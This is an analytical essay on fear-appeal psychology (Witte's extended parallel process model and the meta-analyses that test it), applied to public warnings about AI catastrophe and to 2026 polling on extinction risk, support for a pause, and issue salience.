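# Fear appeals, efficacy and hope in messaging about AI catastrophe

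## Warnings about AI as fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move people to a recommended action. Examples include a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet and a road-safety film that tells drivers to fasten their seat belts. Psychologists have run experiments on such messages since the 1950s, mostly about health, where the person who sees the message can usually follow the advice alone, soon, and for their own benefit. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have issued similar warnings about artificial intelligence, which they think may kill vast numbers of people unless governments and companies change course. It is unclear how far the results of these experiments apply to a danger that only collective, political action can avert, and few experiments have addressed the question directly.

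"AI catastrophe" can mean mass death that AI systems cause or help someone to cause, a permanent loss of human control over such systems, or human extinction. The best-known warning is a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and signed by several hundred researchers and executives. A new round of warnings came in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a researcher at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, had resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Several of the people who issue these warnings therefore also build the technology they warn about, which is unusual for a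 public warning.

### The parts of a fear appeal

Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* gives the example of a notice about icy pavements on a university campus. The notice tells students that falls cause more than 1,500 deaths and 300,000 injuries a year, and recommends ice cleats, which are spiked soles that strap onto shoes. According to the chapter, whether a student buys the cleats depends on four beliefs.

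Two of the four beliefs concern the danger and together make up perceived threat. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and susceptibility is how likely a person thinks it is to happen to them. A student in Florida can agree that a fall on ice is serious and still ignore a notice about wearing cleats, because Florida rarely has ice. The other two beliefs concern the remedy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would avert the danger, in this case that cleats stop people from slipping. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action. A student who trusts cleats but cannot afford them lacks self-efficacy.

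The communication scholar Kim Witte combined these beliefs in 1992 in the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who see little threat ignore the message. People who see a large threat and a workable remedy act on the danger (danger control), while people who see a large threat and no workable remedy respond to their own fear instead, by avoiding or denying the subject (fear control). Worthington concludes from this model and later reviews that a writer should use fear only when the audience already believes in the remedy or the message itself can make them believe in it.

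Different techniques also raise each belief. Vivid description raises severity, and personal wording ("You face a 40% chance") raises susceptibility. Examples of past success raise response efficacy. Encouragement raises self-efficacy, as does a reminder that the action is cheap and that similar people have managed it.

### An extinction warning taken apart

The signatories of the 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the cleats notice, the statement is only half a fear appeal, because it contains a warning but no advice on what readers can do.

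Warnings about human extinction from AI already describe the most severe outcome, the death of everyone, so a writer can gain little by adding to its severity but can make it easier or harder to picture. Susceptibility is unusual because extinction would strike every reader, which leaves doubt only about whether it will happen at all. Writers can offer arguments and experts' estimates on that question, but they have no past cases to count, as they do when warning about falls.

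Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public on AI, partly because people engage badly with dangers they cannot connect to their own experience. Belief in an AI takeover, they write, feels to most people like a leap of faith. They also consider a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion on nuclear war even though a full-scale one had never happened. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of them remembered bombed cities. This is reasonable, but the psychological evidence behind it is weaker than they allow. They rely on the "self-reference effect", the finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. It does not show that people cannot believe in, or vote on, something new.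 Polls in 2026 suggest that a lack of precedent has not kept most Americans from taking the possibility of AI catastrophe seriously.

The warning differs most from the notice in its remedy. The 2023 sentence gives ordinary readers nothing to do and, if it addresses anyone, addresses governments. More recent warnings do propose actions. Amodei asked companies to slow down, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Citizens cannot do either of these things themselves, but they can vote, write to a representative, give money or join a march, in the hope that enough others do the same and that the government then acts.

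This splits response efficacy in two. The reader has to believe that a slowdown or a ban would avert the danger, including in countries that have not agreed to it, and also that a letter to a senator would help to bring the slowdown about. Self-efficacy becomes nearly trivial, since almost anyone can write a letter. A researcher who borrowed the standard questions from a health study could therefore record high self-efficacy in a person who feels helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, described that helplessness to reporters in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026): "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He lacked something closer to collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal, which the cleats notice does not need to cover.

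Cleats protect the person who wears them, but a successful pause would also protect the people who opposed it, just as much as those who campaigned for it, so a purely self-interested reader does best to let others do the work. Suppose, for illustration, that one letter raises the chance of an effective law by one in a hundred million, and that the law would lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. The letter improves the writer's own chance of survival by one in a billion, which is worth less than the price of a stamp. Across eight billion people, however, it saves eight lives in expectation. An AI warning thus gives people almost no reason to act for their own safety but possibly a strong one to act for everyone's. Health appeals mostly rely on people's wish to protect themselves, so their record is a weak guide to the effect of asking people to protect everyone.

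People also get no feedback on whether measures against AI catastrophe are working. Someone who wears cleats all winter and doesn't fall has some evidence that the cleats work. If the world pauses AI development and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to tell whether the pause prevented one.

### Where the public stands

Most of the evidence on public belief is American, and much of it dates from the weeks after the September 2026 warnings. Public First, a London polling firm working for Politico, surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.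 The difference by party was mild. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain.

Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured worry instead of likelihood. In the poll, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. But when asked which troubled them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

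Timing matters for all these numbers, because a week of headlines about a danger probably affects how people answer polls about it. An earlier poll, which asked a stricter question, gave a lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction by AI likely when The Argument, an American magazine, polled them between 29 May and 3 June. The wordings of the two questions differ too much to show a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is more useful because it covers a longer period, comparing the share of people concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023 with a recent figure. Over those three years of warnings, the share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

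Outside the United States, the figures are comparable where they exist. Russian Field, a polling firm, asked 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% answered "definitely" and 41% "rather justified", while 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Worry was more common among Russians over 60 (68%) than among those under 30 (49%). In the United States, by contrast, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in October that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

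Support for pausing AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Public First offered two, and 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public wanted to slow AI without stopping it. Milder measures have much broader support, with 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents saying they would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A message that recommends a halt therefore goes further than most of its audience now supports, whereas most people already accept safety testing.

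People who accept the warnings may still doubt the remedy. In Chapman University's yearly survey of what Americans fear, the top answer in April 2026 was corrupt government officials, whom 61.1% feared, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Government officials would have to write and enforce an AI law. Few of the Associated Press's respondents thought that either major party had an advantage in handling AI, so it is not obvious to them how a worried person should vote. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI firms. About half of the Politico sample believed that the AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% attributed the warnings to marketing, so people can evidently think a speaker sincere and still not trust him to fix the problem.

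### Issue salience

None of these polls measures how highly people rank the danger among the problems that matter to them, which political scientists call issue salience. Politicians respond to salience, and when it is low, lobbies and officials decide policy with little interference from the public.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public ranked AI below problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though around 60% expressed concern about losing control of it. The survey took place more than a year before the warnings of September 2026, and AI may well have risen in the ranking since. But Jain's figures from June 2026 show the same gap between concern and priority, with only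 6% of voters putting AI among their two most important issues.

In Jain's sample, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue, so only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, barely more than the 6% among voters in general. Because these figures are so small, rounding could shift the 7% by a couple of points either way. There are several competing explanations for why belief doesn't lead to action, including avoidance and fatalism, the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone does.

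The Chapman survey seems to point the other way. Of its 1,221 respondents, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third among all fears, and 49.7% of AI hurting the economy, which ranked seventh, ahead of climate change. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presents this as AI climbing the chart. According to Gazzetta, though, the researchers first asked specifically about AI in 2026, so there is no earlier ranking to compare. The survey also measures how frightened people are of each item on a list, and people can fear many things but vote on only a few. The AI fears that ranked high were about damage to elections and the economy, which Americans have seen before in other forms.

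### Reading the size of an effect

A poll measures an audience's current opinion. To learn whether a message changes that opinion, researchers show the message to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and compare the two. They usually report the difference as an effect size d, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ from one another. Suppose support for a pause is measured from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If people who saw no warning average 50 and people who saw one average 57.25, d is 7.25 divided by 25, or 0.29.

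Dividing the difference between group averages by the standard deviation allows comparison of studies that use different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.29 means that the average person who saw the message scored higher than about 61% of those who did not. The two groups still largely overlap. A randomly chosen person who saw the message would outscore a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

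Whether a shift of 0.29 standard deviations is small depends on how common the behaviour already is. If 48% of people support a pause and a warning shifts everyone's underlying attitude by that much, support rises to about 59%, turning a plurality into a solid majority. If 5% of people do something, such as writing to a representative, the same shift raises the share to about 9%. That is a much larger relative gain, but about nine in ten people still don't act.

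These conversions assume that the warning moves everybody by a similar amount, so they would not hold for a message that persuades liberals and irritates conservatives. An average can also hide a difference between health and political campaigns. If 4% more students buy cleats, those students are safer at once, whatever the others do, whereas letters to Congress from 4% more citizens make nobody safer until they change a law, which then protects everyone.

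## The extended parallel process model and the evidence for it

Witte built the extended parallel process model out of three earlier accounts of fear. In the 1950s Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley treated fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people try to end, so a frightening message would work if following its advice brought relief. Howard Leventhal proposed in 1970 that people respond to a warning by dealing with the danger and, in parallel, with their own fear. Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, from 1975, shifted attention from the emotion to people's judgements of the danger and the remedy. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), Witte objected that these theories explained why frightening messages often worked but not why some had a boomerang effect, moving people in the opposite direction to the one intended. She kept Leventhal's two responses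 and Rogers's judgements and restored fear to the explanation. She argued that thoughts about threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, whereas fear itself leads them to reject it.

### From warning to response

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes readers as making two judgements, the first of which is about the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they stop there, and the advice in the rest of the message has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US government advised 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they tended to assume that their own homes had less radon than average. People who thought radon was a serious problem in their own home were more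 inclined to test. If Witte is right, it would be just as useless to tell the fifth or so of Americans who see little or no risk of AI destroying humanity how easy it is to write to a senator.

If the threat seems large, the reader then judges the remedy against it. In the model, threat determines how strongly she responds, and efficacy determines whether she responds with danger control or fear control. A sunbather who believes that sunscreen prevents skin cancer, and that she can use it, puts it on, which is danger control. One who believes that it is too late for her tries not to think about cancer, which is fear control. Witte also counts playing down the danger as fear control, along with reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that a message seems to threaten. She measured reactance by asking people whether they felt manipulated.

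When a message contains no remedy, readers fall back on their past experience and existing beliefs. Readers of the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, for instance, must judge for themselves what governments can do, and many Americans doubt that governments can do much.

Governments have made a similar mistake with nuclear power. Witte recounts that after the Chernobyl accident, European authorities assured people that their own countries' reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear power stations found that only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. The authorities were trying to lower the perceived threat when people were asking about efficacy. Governments can plan to evacuate the area around a reactor, but nobody can offer a similar plan for human extinction, so an AI warning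 can only recommend prevention.

In Witte's model, the critical point is the level of threat at which fear control takes over. Readers who are highly confident in the remedy never reach it, so each increase in threat makes them more willing to act. Readers with almost no confidence reach it at once. Those with middling confidence become more willing to act as the threat grows, until it seems too large for the remedy and they give up. A campaigner who makes a warning more frightening without making the remedy more convincing would first gain these readers' support and then lose it.

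Witte also sorted hazards by threat and efficacy. In her classification, people see aviation, handguns and coal mining as dangerous but manageable, and nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste, fallout from nuclear weapons and DNA technology as dangerous and beyond their control. She inferred this from older research on which hazards people dread and which they find unfamiliar, and she admitted that the fit was imperfect. AI catastrophe, which is unfamiliar and potentially fatal to everyone, would presumably belong with the nuclear hazards.

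Her account of how people respond to those hazards shows how much the model depends on its origins in health. People who live beside a reactor, she writes, may deny the risk, ignore it, or show reactance "through angry protests". She treats protest as a way of managing fear, as if it did nothing about the reactor. That makes sense when the recommended action is to learn an evacuation route, but protesters can also get a reactor closed. Campaigners on AI recommend marching, among other actions. A researcher who applied Witte's categories unchanged would count marchers as people on whom the warning had failed.

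### Scoring an audience

In 1996 Witte and colleagues published the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, a questionnaire that campaigners can use before writing a message to find out whether their audience is in danger control or fear control. People rate statements about each of the four beliefs, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A skin-cancer version from the University of Dundee includes "It is possible that I will develop skin cancer" and statements about whether the person finds sunscreen easy to use. The campaigner subtracts the total threat rating from the total efficacy rating. A positive result indicates danger control, so the message can stress the danger as long as it also presents the remedy. A negative result indicates fear control, so the message should cover only the remedy, because the audience is already frightened enough.

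Suppose a woman in Ohio has read several warnings about AI, and the latest one asks her to join a march in Washington. Each belief is measured with three statements, so its score can range from 3 to 21.

| Belief | One of the three statements | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Human extinction caused by AI would be a terrible harm | 21 |
| Susceptibility | I am at risk of dying in an AI catastrophe | 14 |
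| Response efficacy | Joining the march would help to prevent an AI catastrophe | 4 |
| Self-efficacy | I am able to travel to Washington for the march | 6 |

Her efficacy score of 10 minus her threat score of 35 gives −25, which is well into the fear control range. Under the rule, the campaigner should stop describing the danger to her and instead explain why marches work and how she can get to one.

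The result depends on the wording, however. If the warning asks her to write to her senator instead, her self-efficacy might rise to 20 while she still thinks the action nearly pointless, and her result improves to −11. If the researcher then asks about response efficacy in terms of policy, with statements such as "A worldwide halt to the most advanced AI would prevent a catastrophe", she may well agree and score 17. Her efficacy total is then 37 and her result is +2, which counts as danger control. She still believes that a halt would work, that she can write a letter, and that her letter would do nothing to bring about a halt. The revised questions don't measure the last belief, which is the one that keeps her from acting. Health researchers rarely have this problem, because the action they ask about, such as applying sunscreen, is also what prevents the harm.

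### The objection to subtracting

The questions could be improved, but subtracting the threat score from the efficacy score is also a problem. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) explains that several researchers have argued for multiplying the beliefs instead. A person who thinks that a harm cannot happen, or that nothing can be done about it, has no reason to act, however high her other scores are. Multiplication reflects this because a zero for any belief makes the total zero. With subtraction, a man who is certain that AI is harmless and that letters to senators work very well would get almost the highest possible score on Witte's scale, although in her own model he does nothing, because he sees no threat. Witte dealt with such cases by saying that threat must pass a threshold before people respond at all, but she never gave the threshold a number.

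Adding severity to susceptibility causes a similar problem, especially for extinction. Nearly everyone will give extinction the maximum severity, so a reader who thinks it impossible still gets a threat score of 24 out of 42. Witte had a milder version of this problem with AIDS, which almost all her participants rated as extremely serious. She replaced the severity questions by asking participants to rank death from AIDS against six other ways to die, including drowning and being buried alive. That gave her some variation, but the combined threat measure became less reliable. Ranking ways to die would not help with AI, where people disagree mainly about probability.

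The logical case for multiplying is stronger than the empirical one. Rogers multiplied the beliefs in his original 1975 theory, but in his 1983 revision he added severity and susceptibility because studies had not found the pattern he expected. The National Cancer Institute's review cites work by Neil Weinstein, who found that severity and susceptibility multiply, but only when people thought the harm less likely than not. He also warned that this would be hard to detect in a study comparing groups with fewer than 400 people. Most people who worry about extinction from AI probably think it less likely than not, so the multiplied version may fit them better.

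A difference score also hides which belief predicts action. If people who believe in a remedy are more likely to act, and the threat they perceive makes no difference, efficacy minus threat will still predict action because it contains efficacy. *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, a study of COVID-19 messages with a preregistered analysis plan, found, for example, that perceived efficacy predicted people's intentions to follow the advice and detected no significant effect of perceived threat.

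Witte first tested the formula in two small studies. She gave AIDS-prevention messages to 40 students in one and 146 in the other, and compared students with positive and negative scores. Students with positive scores had better attitudes to condoms in both studies. Their stated intentions differed little, especially in the larger study, where the averages were 5.68 and 5.64 on a seven-point scale. Six weeks later, the difference in reported condom use was not statistically significant either. Witte called the results preliminary and the statistical support weak.

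Even the difference in attitudes is hard to interpret. In the larger study, Witte measured attitudes partly by asking whether condoms were effective, but the score already included a question about whether condoms prevent AIDS, so some of the correlation comes from asking the same thing twice. She also standardised the scores, measuring each student against the sample average. About half of any sample will therefore be classed as in fear control, as in both studies (19 of 39 and 67 of 145), even if everybody is calm or everybody is terrified. A campaigner could use such scores to identify the more helpless readers in an audience, but not to find out whether the audience as a whole feels helpless.

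### Experiments on threat and efficacy together

Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire whether efficacy changes the effect of a warning, because people who believe in a remedy may differ from others in many ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups read a strong warning and two read a weak one. In each pair, one group reads that the remedy works, and the other reads that it doesn't or reads nothing about it.

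These experiments bear on two claims that writers on fear appeals often treat as one. The weak efficacy claim is that a warning works less well when people have no remedy they believe in. The strong efficacy claim is that such a warning backfires, leaving people less likely to act than if they had never seen it. A researcher can test the weak claim by comparing a warning that includes a convincing remedy with one that doesn't. Testing the strong claim requires comparing people who saw a frightening warning and no good remedy with people who saw no warning, or at least a much milder one.

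The best-known summary of the evidence is Witte and Allen's (2000) *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, which statistically pooled many studies. They concluded that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages produced the most behaviour change, and that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. A person can resent a warning and still follow it, so the second finding does not prove, as people often claim, that fear without a remedy backfires. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, describe a study of cigarette warning labels in four countries in which smokers who showed more reactance were slightly more likely to try to quit. Witte and Allen's final analysis also combined response efficacy with self-efficacy, so it does not show which of the two mattered.

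Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much stricter. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. Only six studies qualified. In them, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). If 5% of people would have acted anyway, the first effect would raise the share to about 9% and the second to about 17%.

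Raising efficacy when threat was already high therefore had more than twice the effect of raising threat when efficacy was already high. If this held for AI, a campaigner addressing the many Americans who already see a serious risk would do better to spend her time on the remedy than on making the risk more vivid. But the exact numbers come from only six studies, and each participant decided only about their own behaviour. Peters and colleagues advise using threatening messages only when pilot studies show that the messages raise efficacy. An AI campaigner could easily follow this advice by asking test readers, before and after they read a message, whether they think their own action would help.

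In 2014, Paschal Sheeran and colleagues pooled a broader set of studies, covering any intervention designed to make people feel more at risk, whether or not it used fear. According to Bigsby and Albarracín's summary in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), interventions that also raised people's belief in the remedy outperformed those that didn't by d = 0.38, across eight comparisons. Those that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy outperformed those that raised neither by d = 0.98, across seven. The second effect is very large for this field, but part of it may be due to other differences between the interventions, since those that changed both beliefs were probably better designed in other ways too.

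Bigsby and Albarracín's review is the largest of these on efficacy, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. They looked at what each message contained and compared people who read a fear appeal with people who read a milder message or none. Fear appeals that said the recommended action works had an average effect of d = 0.35 on intentions and behaviour, against 0.18 for those that did not address whether it works. Saying that the action was easy, or that readers could do it, made no detectable difference (0.29 with such statements and 0.31 without).

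This seems to contradict Sheeran and colleagues, who found that self-efficacy added a great deal. But Sheeran and colleagues grouped interventions by whether people's beliefs had changed, while Bigsby and Albarracín grouped messages by the information in them. A leaflet that says "You can do it!" contains self-efficacy information but may leave the reader no more confident. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the self-efficacy passages in these experiments may also have been weaker than the passages about the remedy. They found only one manuscript among 84 in which researchers varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy, so the finding that self-efficacy information adds nothing depends mainly on comparisons between studies that differed in many other ways.

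They then analysed the 19 comparisons in which experimenters varied the efficacy information within a frightening message. People who read that the remedy works scored d = 0.79 higher than people who read that it doesn't, or who read nothing about whether it does. The difference was about the same whether the message covered only whether the remedy works (0.73) or also the reader's ability to carry it out (0.81).

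Not every experiment shows this gain. Moussaoui and colleagues adapted a Red Cross online course on diseases such as cancer and diabetes and randomly gave 230 adults, mostly in Mexico, one of three versions. One covered only the dangers of smoking, poor diet and other habits, and the other two added practical advice either before or after the dangers. The three groups did not differ significantly in their intention to change. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, so it is weak evidence against an effect as small as 0.2. People who felt more able to protect themselves did intend to change more, whichever version they had seen. As in Bigsby and Albarracín's results, putting advice into a message is not the same as getting people to believe they can act on it.

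### Does a warning without a remedy backfire?

The weak efficacy claim has good support. In the reviews that tested it, frightening messages had larger effects when people also had reason to believe the remedy would work. The gains were largest in the few experiments that directly varied both fear and efficacy.

Advice for practitioners often goes further. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide from an American consortium of universities, says that fear appeals which don't explain how to reduce a risk "can backfire". *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging*, a paper on long-lasting industrial chemicals in drinking water, warns of a "persuasive backlash effect" from too much emphasis on fear. Such messages have surely backfired on some people, but it matters more to a campaigner whether they usually do, and the pooled experiments suggest that they don't.

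The pooled evidence does not support the strong claim in general, which predicts that people who read a frightening message with no good remedy will score below the comparison group. In the studies that Peters and colleagues pooled, threat had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Bigsby and Albarracín found a small positive effect of 0.18 for fear appeals that said nothing about whether the remedy works. Fear appeals that said the remedy was unreliable, for example that people can still become infected with HIV while using a condom, had a positive average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons and 1,311 people. Messages that said the remedy was both unreliable and difficult averaged 0.17 across eight comparisons.

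These last figures are surprising, and probably too favourable. It would be odd if telling people that a precaution fails made them keener to take it. Bigsby and Albarracín point out that researchers may write their frightening messages more persuasively overall than the mild ones they compare them with, so some of the gain may not come from fear. Readers may also not have believed the discouraging part. Most people have heard that condoms prevent HIV infection, and one sentence in an experiment is unlikely to change their minds. There were also few of these messages, and Bigsby and Albarracín ask for more research before anyone draws conclusions from them.

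The same explanation is a reason for caution in applying these findings to AI. When a health message leaves out the remedy, readers usually already know it, such as stopping smoking or using sunscreen. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone has no such knowledge, and may be closer to real helplessness than anybody in these experiments. The strong claim could therefore be false for smoking and true for AI, and only experiments on AI warnings can show whether it is. Until those are done, campaigners have good reason to expect a warning without a remedy to achieve less than a warning with one, but no good reason to assume it will do harm.

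The health experiments may also overstate how much naming a remedy would add to a message about AI. In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, a message about tetanus could state that vaccination is the single most effective way to prevent it, because doctors have counted the cases. No one can truthfully say that about an AI pause or treaty. A writer can give reasons why one might work, or point to arms-control agreements that did, but readers will probably find this less convincing than a vaccine's record.

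In the same review, fear appeals had little effect on collective topics. Four-fifths of the comparisons concerned health, and only 11, with 2,228 people, concerned the environment or social problems. The average effect on those topics was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. An effect of 0.06 would raise the share of people who take an action from 5% to under 6%. The review does not establish that fear appeals fail when the remedy is collective, because messages about dental hygiene, which is an individual matter, also had a small effect (0.10), as did messages about driving (0.13). Another reason for doubt is that the participants were younger and more often female than an electorate. About half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and on average 74% of a sample were women.

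### What remains untested

Lucy Popova reviewed the whole model in 2012 and found that Witte had defined its concepts thoroughly but that researchers measured some of them inconsistently. Of the model's 12 formal propositions, a few had never been explicitly tested, and none had received unequivocal support. She made many of the criticisms above, including those of the additive treatment of the beliefs and the missing threshold. She also objected that the model neglects time and the state an audience is already in when the message arrives.

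The model is hard to refute because it gives no numbers for the threshold or the critical point. Suppose a warning about AI reaches a million people and hardly anyone acts. A defender of the model can explain any such failure after the fact, by saying that the threat fell below the threshold if people weren't frightened, or that it passed the critical point if they were. To tell whether the threat was too weak or too strong, she would need independent evidence of fear control. Witte concedes that this is difficult to get, because people who are avoiding a subject may not know that they are. Calm reasoning can also produce the same behavior as fear control. A voter who thinks extinction is likely and sees no way to influence it may calmly give her attention to housing costs, where she thinks her vote counts.

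Researchers have rarely tested the critical point as Witte stated it. She described one person whose perceived threat rises while their confidence in the remedy stays the same, but most experiments compare different people who each read a single message. Bigsby and Albarracín found too few studies that followed the same people through different levels of fear to include the question in their review.

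The most direct test of the strong claim is hard to justify ethically, because it would require frightening people and then persuading them that nothing can help. Bigsby and Albarracín, citing Popova, say this is probably why so few experiments contain discouraging information. Researchers studying AI could avoid part of the problem, because they wouldn't have to mislead anyone about the remedy. Experts sincerely disagree about whether a pause would work, so researchers could show one group the arguments that it would and another group the arguments that it wouldn't.

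Popova's complaint about the audience's existing state applies especially to AI, because in the autumn of 2026 few Americans were reading their first warning about it. Witte's own formula was meant to account for what people already believe. In principle, a campaigner using it would write different messages for a frightened person and an unconcerned neighbour, but a warning from the head of an AI company reaches both in the same words.

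## Whether stronger fear persuades more

A campaigner warning people about AI has to choose how frightening to be. She could say in one sentence that AI might kill everyone, or she could pay for a film that shows it happening. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether more frightening messages persuade more people. In the linear model they do, so the film would win. In the curvilinear model, persuasion follows an inverted U. It rises at first because some fear gives people a reason to act, then falls as more fear makes them stop listening, avoid the subject or dismiss the message. Witte's model also has a turning point, but it depends on how much the audience trusts the remedy, whereas the inverted U in its simple form applies to everyone.

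### A lecture on teeth

The argument began with an experiment on dental hygiene that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953. Allen summarised it in *Attitude and Opinion Change* for teachers who used films and slides. Janis and Feshbach recorded a 15-minute illustrated lecture in three versions, with the same speaker, the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body. The moderate version described the same dangers in a factual tone, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. The participants were 200 high-school students in Connecticut, who each heard one version or served in a control group. They filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

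All three versions taught the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong version rated it more interesting and higher in quality, but they also disliked it most and complained most about its content. Students who heard the minimal version followed the advice most, while the strong version produced no significant change in how students looked after their teeth. The minimal group also best resisted arguments against the lecture that students encountered a week later. Janis and Feshbach concluded that the strong lecture had left students tense without reassuring them enough, which gave them a motive to ignore or play down the danger.

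Writers often cite this experiment as evidence for the inverted U, but it fits that shape only loosely. The model predicts that the moderate lecture would do best, and it did not. If persuasion does rise and then fall as fear increases, the peak in this experiment came at a level of fear so low that the speaker barely mentioned the danger.

According to *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, several teams replicated the dental result, but others soon found the opposite. Howard Leventhal and colleagues persuaded more Yale students to take a free tetanus injection with a very frightening message than with a moderate one, and Chester Insko and colleagues also found that high fear persuaded more than low fear. In one attempted replication with Air Force recruits, the researchers could not get their versions of the dental lecture to produce different amounts of fear.

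### Why two levels of fear are not enough

Conflicting results like these can all be correct if persuasion follows an inverted U. Suppose there are five levels of fear, and persuasion rises steadily from 10 at the first level to 30 at the third, then falls steadily back to 10 at the fifth. A team that compares the first and third levels will find that more fear persuades more, a team that compares the third and fifth will find that it persuades less, and a team that compares the second and fourth will find no difference. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) describes this mixture of results in the literature.

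One team's "moderate" message may be as mild as another team's "low" one, so researchers who pool studies with only two levels of fear cannot tell whether persuasion rises steadily with fear or peaks and then falls. They need studies in which the same team showed comparable people at least three levels, so that the middle level lies between the other two. Even then, if all three messages are fairly mild, they may all fall below the peak, and the results will show a steady rise whichever model is right.

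### The largest test

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals up to that time. It covered 127 articles drawn from 430 reports, 9% of them unpublished, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study was an experiment that compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The researchers averaged each sample's effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single effect size, d.

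The average was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.35. Tannenbaum and colleagues found "no identified circumstances under which [fear appeals] backfire", meaning that no category had an average significantly below zero when they sorted the samples by type of message, recommended action and audience. The lowest average, −0.11, was for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something they took pride in, and its confidence interval included zero.

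Some individual samples did show backfiring. In a 1966 experiment on smoking and lung cancer, which included 52 smokers, those who saw the frightening message were much less likely than those in the comparison group to do what it recommended (d = −1.57). At the other extreme, one sample had a d of 3.01. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the variation among the effects behind the 0.29 average reflects real differences rather than chance.

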